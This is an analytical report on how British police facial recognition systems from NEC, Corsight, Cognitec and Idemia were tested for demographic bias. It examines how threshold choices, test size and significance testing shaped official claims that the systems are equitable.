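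When a test finds no errors, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the tester knew the error rate perfectly. ISO/IEC tells testers to use the rule of three instead. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible error rate is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. So if 300 independent trials produce no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is 1% or less. In a reading list, NIST (2015) traces the rule to several papers, including a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

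For the whole group of volunteers, the bound is 3/3,988, or 0.075%, which is about one false alert in 1,300 searches of the 180,000-image list. For the 600 or so walks by Black women, it is 0.5%. Both bounds assume that the walks were independent, which they were not. If the 600 walks are equivalent to about 170 independent ones, in line with the estimate for the whole test, the bound for Black women rises to about 1.8%. On a watchlist of 18,000, a tenth as long, that would be 0.18%, or one in 560. The author calculated all these bounds.

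The true rate is very probably far lower than that, because false alerts were already scarce at a threshold of 60 and fall steadily as the threshold rises. But this belief rests mainly on the trend across thresholds, which starts from a large disparity, and the row of zeros adds little evidence.

Mansfield and Wayman also give a rule for tests that do find errors. If a test records at least 30 errors, the tester can say with 90% confidence that the true rate lies no more than 30% above or below the measured one. With at least 11 errors, the margin is 50%. The seven false alerts from the entire group of volunteers are too few for even the looser standard, before they are divided by sex or ethnicity. Both rules assume independent trials, so Mansfield and Wayman call them over-optimistic for biometrics.

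### How a shorter watchlist changes the verdict

The second criterion in the National Physical Laboratory's assessment allows a significant difference if it is "inconsequential" for the people affected. The laboratory judges this by whether the group with the highest FPIR, Black women, stays below one false alert in 1,000 searches. The result depends on the length of the watchlist.

| Threshold | FPIR for Black women, watchlist of 18,000 | Equitable? | FPIR for Black women, watchlist of 1,800 | Equitable? |
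|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.267% | No | 0.027% | Yes |
| 45 | 0.502% | No | 0.051% | Yes |
| 40 | 1.024% | No | 0.103% | No |

The laboratory estimated FPIR for these shorter watchlists by dividing the FPIR it measured on the list of 180,000 by ten or a hundred, without running the shorter lists. This assumes that when false alerts are rare, their number is proportional to the number of faces on the list. At a threshold of 50, dividing by ten changes the verdict from no to yes, even though the algorithm, volunteers and threshold are the same. The ratio between groups also stays the same, with Black women's FPIR about five times the overall rate on either list.

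There is a decent argument for the changed verdict. Cutting the list from 18,000 to 1,800 lowers a Black woman's risk each time she passes the cameras from about one in 375 to one in 3,750, and she may reasonably care more about that than about the ratio. Raising the threshold by about 12 points would reduce the risk by as much, but shortening the list doesn't make the system worse at recognising the people who remain on it. So a shorter watchlist protects people, unlike a smaller test.

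But the limit was not designed to measure fairness. The College of Policing offers 1 in 1,000 as an overall false alert rate that "operational experience to date" suggests forces should meet in most scenarios. It does not specify how much the rate may differ between two groups. A system with an FPIR of 0.09% for Black women and zero for white men would pass. The limit also applies per search, so it does not cap the number of people wrongly flagged. The College notes that this number depends heavily on how many people walk past, and the laboratory estimates that 38,000 did so on the busiest of its five days.

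The National Physical Laboratory assesses whether a difference is consequential only after finding it significant, so when a test is too small to detect a difference, the laboratory never assesses the harm. At a threshold of 55 with a watchlist of 18,000, the projected FPIR for Black women is 0.083%, or about one in 1,200, which is just inside the limit. But the standard error is also 0.083 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be twice the limit.

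The "no" at a threshold of 50 is also fragile. By the author's arithmetic, leaving out the one woman with ten false alerts would cut the rate for Black women on the 18,000 list from 0.267% to about 0.10%, almost exactly the limit. There is no good reason to leave her out, since a real crowd will also contain people like her, but a different 60 volunteers might have produced a different verdict.

Dividing by ten also adjusts only for the length of the watchlist, not its makeup, and real watchlists will not have the even mix of sexes and ethnic groups that the laboratory's list had.

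### The choice of test

Missed matches are common enough for the test to have some power, but here the result depends on which test the analyst chooses. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised Black men on 94.3% of their walks and white men on 86.5%, the highest and lowest TPIRs of the six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. These rates have standard errors of 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, so the 7.8-point gap between them has a standard error of √(1.4² + 2.1²), or about 2.5 points. The gap is about three standard errors wide, and a test of those two groups alone gives p ≈ 0.002 by the author's arithmetic. The National Physical Laboratory reports p = 0.15, which it describes as "statistically not significant".

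The laboratory's figure comes from an analysis of variance, which tests whether the six averages differ by more than chance would explain. Four of the averages are nearer the middle, and they dilute the contrast between the highest and lowest. Using this test is defensible because an analyst who looks at six groups and then tests the widest gap is choosing from 15 possible pairs, which makes a p-value of 0.002 weaker evidence. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 15, which gives about 0.04, so the difference is still significant, though only just.

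The ordinary analysis of variance also assumes that individual rates vary equally within every group. Black men's personal TPIRs varied about half as much as white men's, so their average is more reliable than the ordinary method allows. When the laboratory compared two groups, it used Welch's t-test, which drops this assumption. Welch also devised a version for three or more groups. Applied to the published averages and standard errors, it gives a p-value of about 0.02, while the ordinary version gives about 0.16, close to the laboratory's own result. Both p-values are this report's calculations from rounded figures, so the second decimal place is unreliable, but they fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

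A statistically significant difference would not explain why the system recognised Black men more often. More Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly Circus session on 28 July, which had the highest true positive identification rate (TPIR), and the laboratory says this contributed to the differences between groups. A better analysis would compare groups within each session.

The laboratory mentions that when many tests are run, some will be significant by chance. It does not correct for this, noting that stricter cut-offs would make it easier to miss a real difference. That was the right decision for a study in which missing a difference counts as a pass. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a University of Cambridge study of the same algorithm found that its advantage in recognising Black men was statistically significant. The force therefore had two expert reports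 that disagreed about whether its system had passed.

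## Choosing a setting for live facial recognition in Britain

British police forces commission tests like these because a court told them to check for bias. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled partly in his favour. It found, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races, sexes and so on. The force had never tried to find out, itself or through others, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force.

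The judges did not find that the software was biased, and they set no error rate, maximum disparity or minimum test size. The duty is to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software is biased, so a force can do much to meet it by commissioning an independent report. Whoever decides what the report will count as equitable therefore has a lot of influence.

### The test of NEC's software

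The Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police both use NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. The Met obtained Home Office money to test it in 2021, and Mansfield published the results for the National Physical Laboratory in March 2023. The laboratory's test used 405 volunteers and a watchlist of about 178,000 images. The laboratory later reused the test design and the 2022 video for Corsight.

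Mansfield accepts the system as equitable if there is no variation between groups (for example, because nobody set off a false alert), if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it is inconsequential in practice. Only the third condition concerns what happens to people, and it is the only one in the report's glossary, which defines an equitable deployment as one where any differences in outcome are inconsequential. In the results, however, Mansfield also accepts a difference that is merely not statistically significant.

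| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | People falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white people. At a setting of 0.56, the software therefore falsely matched 1 in 5 Black volunteers, 1 in 12 Asian volunteers and 1 in 57 white volunteers. The laboratory found this difference significant (p < 0.01). At 0.60 and above, it found no significant difference and judged false alerts equitable by sex, ethnicity and age. It recommended that forces use 0.60 or higher where they can.

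Probably nobody searched for a threshold that would pass. NEC ships NeoFace with a default threshold of 0.60, and the laboratory built its range of test thresholds around that default. It also fixed the 5% significance level in advance. The laboratory recommended 0.60 after the results were in, and that is where the test no longer detects a difference. But it also gave a second reason, keeping false alerts of any kind to a minimum, which is a good reason to raise a threshold.

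The table has two rows for 0.60 because the laboratory also loosened the settings that decide which faces the software tries to match. This raised the TPIR from 85% to 89%, the figure in the report's summary, and added two false alerts. The people affected changed from two Asian and four Black volunteers to four Asian and three Black volunteers. With so few people, a small change to a different setting can alter the demographic breakdown.

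Missed matches came even closer to failing. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%, with a p-value of 0.051. The laboratory's rules count that as equitable because it is above 0.05. The p-value comes from comparing the lowest-scoring of six groups with the rest, which makes it weaker evidence of a real difference. But Mansfield notes that which differences are statistically significant can vary with the threshold, and this one could easily have been significant at 0.59 or 0.61.

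### Seven people at 0.60

The report says the imbalance among the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 is not significant. It gives no p-value, but it includes the counts, so a reader can run the test.

None of the seven was white, although white people made up 45% of the volunteers in the three ethnic groups. If every volunteer had been equally likely to be among the seven, this would happen about 1.5% of the time. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for small counts, adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as unlikely as the observed one. By the author's calculation, it gives a p-value of 0.017 for ethnicity. With the stricter face detection, and six people rather than seven, the p-value is 0.027. Both are below the laboratory's cut-off of 0.05.

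The result for age is much clearer. All seven were between 21 and 30, an age group that supplied about a quarter of the volunteers, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. This age group also accounts for nine of the 15 people falsely matched at the lower threshold of 0.58, and 18 of the 33 at 0.56. The report's discussion of false alerts mentions only ethnicity, but its conclusion covers age as well.

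These p-values need some caution. The laboratory compared people by sex, ethnicity and age, and multiplying the p-values by three to allow for this brings the one for ethnicity to almost exactly 0.05 and leaves the one for age well below it. If one of the seven had been white, the p-value for ethnicity would have been above 0.1. The exact test also counts each person once, while the laboratory may have compared individual false alert rates, as it did for other results, and the two methods can give different answers. The evidence at 0.60 is therefore ambiguous on ethnicity, though it weakly suggests a difference, and it is hard to reconcile with equal treatment by age.

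Mansfield's estimates of false alert rates on realistic watchlists are a better basis for judging the practical effect. For a London list of 10,000 images, with a demographic mix based on the Met's arrests, a threshold of 0.60 gives Black women, Black men and Asian men a risk of between one in 4,300 and one in 4,700 each time they pass the camera. The risk for Asian women and for white people of both sexes is below one in 10,000. At 0.56, the estimate for Black women rises to one in 920. But on a South Wales list of 1,000 images, every group's risk is below one in 30,000 even at 0.56. Someone could reasonably call the difference between groups inconsequential there without a significance test, as long as the list stays that short and the crowds are not enormous.

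### How the police described the result

Others soon dropped the finding's qualifications. Parliament's science office reported it as "no difference". In August 2025, before the Notting Hill Carnival, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, assured campaigners that the algorithm did not perform in a way that showed bias. Both statements were about the algorithm in general, although the test had found a significant difference at 0.56 and had failed to find one only at some other settings.

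Pete Fussey, who had led an independent review of the Met's early trials, disputed this claim because it rested on only seven false matches, Biometric Update reported. The Met replied that it had followed the laboratory's advice about settings and now ran the system at 0.64, where the test had produced no false alerts.

Fussey was right about the sample, and the position is slightly worse for the Met than he suggested, because the seven matches were unevenly split. As the Met replied, moving from 0.60 to 0.64 reduces everyone's risk of a false alert, although it lowered TPIR by six percentage points in the laboratory's test. But this does not answer Fussey's complaint, because the remaining risk may still be shared unequally.

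In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Met counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned on the street. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force described the demographic imbalances as not statistically significant.

Whether that is correct depends on who walked past the cameras, which nobody knows precisely because the system deletes the biometric data of people it does not match. By the author's calculation, the crowd would have to have been at least 44% Black for eight out of ten to be unremarkable. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black, and no borough came close to 44%. Some deployments may have taken place on streets with a far higher share than their borough, and a watchlist with many Black men on it will produce more false matches for Black men. But the watchlist's makeup would only explain the disparity, not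 remove it. On these figures, "not statistically significant" is very hard to believe. The overall rate, about one in 300,000, is still very low, and the Met would have had a stronger case if it had simply said that.

### The High Court case

In February 2024, the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker near London Bridge at the time, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy on live facial recognition. The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

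Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, in breach of the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The court found that the policy's rules on locations, watchlists and authorisation constrained that discretion enough. Those rules date from September 2024, after Thompson's misidentification. The case was not about thresholds, and the court's summary does not mention them.

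The claimants also did not rely on the equality duty that had decided part of the *Bridges* case. Discrimination came up in argument, but the court was not persuaded that it affected the policy's lawfulness. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges as saying that the risk was "no more than faintly asserted". So the court did not endorse 0.60, 0.64 or any other setting as fair when it ruled for the Met. No court has yet decided whether a non-significant result from a small test satisfies *Bridges*.

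### A threshold from another company's test

Essex Police has used Corsight's software instead since August 2024. In its equality assessment, the force originally promised a threshold "at 0.6 or above" to equalise false positive rates between groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Each company scales its similarity scores differently, so 0.6 on NEC's scale is not equivalent to 0.6 on Corsight's. Essex was also running its cameras at 55 out of 100, which would have been below the promised threshold even if the scales had matched.

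Big Brother Watch found the error. In *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025), its head of research accused the force of relying on "shaky evidence". Essex Police has since corrected the document. The current version, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), states that any threshold is specific to the software it was set for.

Jennings, the detective superintendent in charge of the project, also explains why the force chose 55. In July 2024 it tested the system on police officers of various ages and ethnicities, recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45, and concluded that 45 was safe. It then raised the threshold to 55 to be cautious. Essex had been using 55 for months before either of the studies it now cites, so it did not search for the setting that would look fairest. However, the trial was poor evidence that 45 was safe, and the laboratory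 later recorded dozens of false positives at that threshold with a far longer watchlist.

### Two studies of the same software

The force then asked the University of Cambridge to test the system on the street. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people it should have, compared with 89% in the laboratory's replay of the 2022 video. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others. The Cambridge team, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, found the ethnic difference statistically significant. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the cameras, the system would pick out about ten more of the Black people.

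This harm is unusual because the people affected are on the watchlist and the system identifies them correctly. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Bland tells Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black. The article's opening line, that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, is misleading because the finding doesn't cover Black passers-by whom the police are not looking for.

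The force and the researchers give different accounts of the misidentifications. Essex Police states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, that Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers considered this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". By the author's calculation, four or more out of six would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence because six people is a tiny number, but it points in the same direction as the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

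The laboratory ran the second study. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the Home Office recommended it after Cambridge had found the disparity, so that the force could get advice on which thresholds would minimise the bias. To its credit, the laboratory repeated its 2022 design instead of designing a new test, since ordering a second test after failing the first looks like seeking a more favourable result. As the previous section described, the system failed at a threshold of 50 and passed at 55.

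The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions. In both, the system recognised Black men best. Only one result was statistically significant, but because both are in the same direction, together they make a real difference more likely. The gaps may also differ in size partly because of the test conditions. As in the exam example, a gap in pass rates is widest when about half of each group passes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the underlying difference that produces a ten-point gap at the Cambridge study's recognition rate would, by the author's calculation, produce a gap of only about five points at the laboratory's rate, which is harder to detect.

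The ethics committee, which advises public services in Essex, told the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed. Essex Police says it followed this advice and favoured neither report. Yet it concludes that a threshold of 55 is equitable, "with no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes", which restates the laboratory's conclusion more strongly. Jennings also attributes to Cambridge the view that the software performs equitably at 55, although Cambridge had found a significant disparity at that threshold.

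The force also cites its own records of alerts, interventions and arrests, which show no disparity. Those records can't be used to compare recognition rates, because outside a staged trial the force can't count the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. It also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

### The pause and the return to 55

Deployments stopped on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings describes each of them. One involved a very low-quality image that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, so a threshold of 56 would have prevented it. The last, which matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child, scored 75.46. The laboratory's test of 401 people had produced no false alerts at 61 or above, even with a list almost a hundred times longer than the ones Essex normally uses.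 That result evidently did not guarantee that there would be none in deployment, and no threshold that the force would consider using could have prevented the alert at 75.46.

The force later also gave the Cambridge findings as a reason for the pause. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, made the pause public in March 2026, when it published an audit it had carried out the previous November. It reported that Essex had stopped "after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks". As Biometric Update notes, the audit concentrated on data protection, on which it gave the force a reasonable level of assurance. The audit did not test the algorithm, but the ICO recommends that all forces routinely test for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist.

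During the pause, Essex tightened its limits on image quality and asked Corsight to reduce the disparity in recognition, which Corsight says it has done. This is welcome, but it complicates the case for a setting of 55. If the vans now use the revised algorithm, neither study tested it, and changing an algorithm can shift its scores for every group.

The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police service's chief scientific adviser, about the threshold. He advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against going below 50 unless the need was exceptional. He said a threshold of 51 was possible, but thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

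That comparison needs rescaling because the 0.23% figure applies only to the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000, while Essex's lists average about 2,000. The force's own record is a more realistic guide. Before the pause, its 76 deployments produced 350 positive alerts and four false ones. By the author's rough arithmetic, a threshold of 51 would have added about seven correct alerts and five false ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much a wrongful stop matters, and reasonable people will disagree about that. The advice, as the force quotes it, concerns total errors and does not address how those errors are distributed between groups.

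Cambridge had recommended a lower threshold, which Essex Police describes as "potentially reducing bias in positive identifications". Going below 55 may therefore reduce the disparity Cambridge found but worsen the one the laboratory found. Essex kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces. That is a good record on false alerts, but it doesn't show who the system fails to recognise.

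In April, Essex Police (2026) published a procedure that makes its approach a standing rule. The officer who authorises a deployment must ordinarily set the threshold at or above the value where no bias "is detected", but may go lower if the intelligence case justifies it. A larger test detects bias at higher thresholds, so the minimum depends on the size of the test. The rule also rests on the assumption that a higher threshold is always fairer. That is at least the cautious assumption for false alerts, but the force's own explanation of the disparity that Cambridge found suggests that a higher threshold would make that disparity worse.

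## The police database search whose threshold was raised and lowered again

In September 2024, a month after Essex Police began using its new cameras, police chiefs learned that an older facial recognition system used by every British force was biased. The system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they arrest. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, then withdrew the order the following month.

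A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software compares it with the custody images and returns a list of candidates, with the most similar face first. Police can limit the list by capping its length, by setting a threshold (a minimum similarity score), or both. Without a threshold the list is never empty, so a search for somebody who is not in the database always returns the wrong people. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, a trained operator reviews the candidates and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

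When a live camera makes a false match, the passer-by bears the consequences. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) points out that a false match in a database search instead affects someone in the database, rather than the person in the picture, and may make them a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Some people in the database were never charged with anything. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) recounts that a judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people released without charge. Nine years later, the biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely, whether or not the person had been convicted.

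### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The database uses software from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory tested it using about 180,000 custody images and photographs of the 401 volunteers from its live camera tests. It ran 3,513 searches with a photograph of the volunteer among the custody images and 3,914 without one. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appear once a threshold limits which candidates the operator sees.

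| Threshold | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, Black | TPIR, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

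At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) differed significantly by sex, ethnicity and age. It was 9.9% for Black women, 5.3% for Asian men and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

Press reports say that the software falsely matches Black women almost 100 times as often as white women at some settings. That ratio is imprecise, because the published averages and standard errors imply that only one white volunteer produced a false match at 0.80, and probably only once. One more or one fewer false match would have changed the ratio greatly. The disparity itself is not in doubt, since the standard error on the Black women's rate is only 2.6 points.

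At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considers the variation in FPIR "too small to be assessed as statistically significant". The author estimates that there were eight or nine false matches at this threshold, about seven of them from searches for Black women, who were 15% of the volunteers. The variation was small in percentage points because, as in the live camera test, few false matches remained, but there is little sign that the imbalance had gone away.

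At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it missed more of the people it should have found, and it missed some groups more than others. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers, and all three differences were significant. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83%.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore removed one measured disparity and exposed another. As in the exam example, the gap between groups is smallest when nearly everyone gets the same result. At 0.80 the software recognises almost everybody it should, so groups can differ little in missed matches, and at 0.90 it falsely matches almost nobody, so they can differ little in false matches. An auditor would call 0.90 fair after checking only false matches, or 0.80 fair after checking only missed ones.

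The two disparities harm different people. A missed match usually helps the suspect but harms the victim of the crime. Police also use these searches to identify people who are missing or dead, and a lower recognition rate for Black people means they get a worse service.

The laboratory's report on Cognitec is more informative than its verdicts on the live systems because the laboratory tested each kind of error at a threshold where the variation was large enough to examine.

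### Rarer false matches, less equally shared

The laboratory calculated FPIR by the demographic group of the person in the searched picture, but a false match puts the candidate at risk. The candidate usually belongs to the same group, but not always, so the laboratory also counted candidates by group. It found that using a threshold "increases the relative imbalance" between groups but makes false matches less frequent for all of them.

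Suppose police run 100 searches for people who are not in the database, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, and the top candidate is a Black woman in 20 searches and a white man in 13. At a threshold of 0.70, only 34 searches return anybody, and the top candidate is a Black woman in about 13 of them (37%) and a white man in one or two (4%). The threshold reduces false matches for both groups, but Black women now come top about nine times as often as white men, up from one and a half times.

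Having no threshold gives the fairest ratio, but every one of those searches then puts an innocent person at the top of a list of suspects. A Black woman in the database has good reason to prefer the higher threshold, even though its ratio is worse.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears as a candidate. If searches followed recent arrest figures, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but the top candidate in 9% of the lists returned at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and the top candidate in 29% of those lists. Comparing these results with those for an equal mix, the National Physical Laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the algorithm does. Its figures assume a database divided equally between the groups, which the real one is unlikely to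 be.

### A month at the higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's work in the winter of 2023. In September 2024, more than a year before the results became public, police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

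The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the order in October.

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would mean about 10,000 fewer searches that gave investigators anything to follow up. But the figures count every search that returned a possible match, right or wrong, so removing a false candidate also counts as a loss. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, the council would need to know how many of the removed candidates were the right person, and the published accounts of its documents don't include that number.

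The laboratory's test can't supply it either. Between thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90, overall TPIR fell only from 99% to 92%, far less than a drop of three quarters. Most of the lost candidates may have been wrong. Real CCTV images may also score much lower than the volunteers' photographs, which were generally sharp and well posed, so that raising the threshold discards more correct matches than it did in the test. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

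The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office has disclosed that at the operational setting the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, this rate (TPIR) was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. The operational threshold is therefore probably about 0.80 or lower, where the disparity in false matches is large and significant.

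The Home Office describes this as a higher chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If that means searches for people who aren't in the database, the circumstances are not very limited, because the police run the search when they don't know who the person is.

### Human review and the arrests that followed

The police have a reasonable argument for the lower threshold. A candidate list is only a set of suggestions, and a false candidate whom the operator rejects loses only some privacy. If operators review the candidates well, a long list with many wrong faces may be worth having to find the right one. The council could also point out that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

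Critics objected to both the reversal and the secrecy around it. Pete Fussey, who had disputed the Met's claims about its cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

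The police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, were harsher. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, wrote of a "concerning in-built bias" in a tool that police had deployed without adequate safeguards. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* quotes them as adding that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework". Liberty (2025), the human rights group that owns the newsroom where Wilding works, called for the rollout of facial recognition to stop until there were safeguards.

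Upgrading the database's software might have spared the police from choosing between more leads and less bias. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database runs version 5.5 of software that has reached version 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

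The argument from human review soon looked weaker. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a database search had matched him to CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage. Officers compared the images before arresting him. Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Police held him for nearly ten hours. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongfully arrested him in 2021.

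Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers relied on their own visual assessment. The case shows that both stages of human review can fail. But one case can't show whether the software's disparity was to blame, since any system that searches 19 million faces will sometimes find a lookalike. Wilding also describes a Black man who won damages from South Wales Police for a wrongful arrest after he appeared 32nd on a list of suggested matches ranked by similarity.

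The lack of reported wrongful arrests was never strong evidence. Until he complained, Choudhury did not know that software had picked him out. People whom police question and release may never learn how they were identified, and there is no count of such people.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same searches on it with the same photographs, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports far better results. The new algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, and the highest score for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between the two produces no errors of either kind for any group in these searches.

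Unlike in the other tests, some thresholds here give a TPIR of 100% with no false matches, which makes the result much more convincing. The laboratory judged the algorithm equitable at all of these thresholds. It also examined lower thresholds, where TPIR is still 100% but false matches appear.

| Threshold | FPIR, everyone | False matches (author's estimate) | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women | Differences in FPIR |
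|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,052 to 3,981 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 2,343 | 1% | 39 | 1.9% | 0.5% | Not significant |
| 2,212 | 2% | 78 | 3.8% | 1.1% | Not significant |
| 2,010 | 5% | 196 | 9.1% | 3.2% | Significant by age only |

The differences were also not significant at a threshold of 2,120, where overall FPIR was 3%. Even so, Black women's FPIR was roughly three to four times white women's at each of the three lower thresholds in the table. This disparity is much smaller than that of Cognitec's algorithm, whose ratio was somewhere near 100 at a similar overall rate.

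The conclusion at 2,010 also depends on which test is used. For Cognitec's algorithm, the laboratory compared Black women's FPIR directly with Black men's and found a significant difference. For Idemia's, it reported a single test across all six groups defined by sex and ethnicity, with a p-value of 0.068. Comparing Black women's FPIR (9.1%) directly with Black men's (3.6%) gives a p-value of about 0.03, calculated for this report from the published figures. That is weak evidence by itself because it is one of several comparisons an analyst could make, but Black women also had the highest FPIR of the six groups in the Cognitec test.

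If the threshold is too high, the disparity in the true positive identification rate (TPIR) returns. At a threshold of 7,727, overall TPIR is 95%, and the laboratory found significantly lower rates for women than for men, and for Black and white people than for Asian people.

These results don't show how the system will perform on 19 million images, about 100 times as many as in the test. In the laboratory's figures, FPIR roughly halves with every 140-point rise in the threshold. If false matches grow in proportion to the size of the database, the threshold would have to rise by about 900 points to keep them as rare as in the test, which would use up almost all of the error-free range. That would hardly matter for photographs as good as the volunteers', because TPIR is still 99% at a threshold of 6,040, but it might matter a lot for grainy CCTV images. The laboratory warns that scores can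 change with image quality, and that police may have to adjust the threshold as a result.

The official descriptions have become less careful over time. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test accurately stated that there are "settings at which there is no significant demographic variation in performance". Within days, a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". This leaves out the settings and is false of the algorithm in general, since the laboratory found significant differences at 2,010 and 7,727. By November 2026, the Home Office was calling the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which no significance test could prove.

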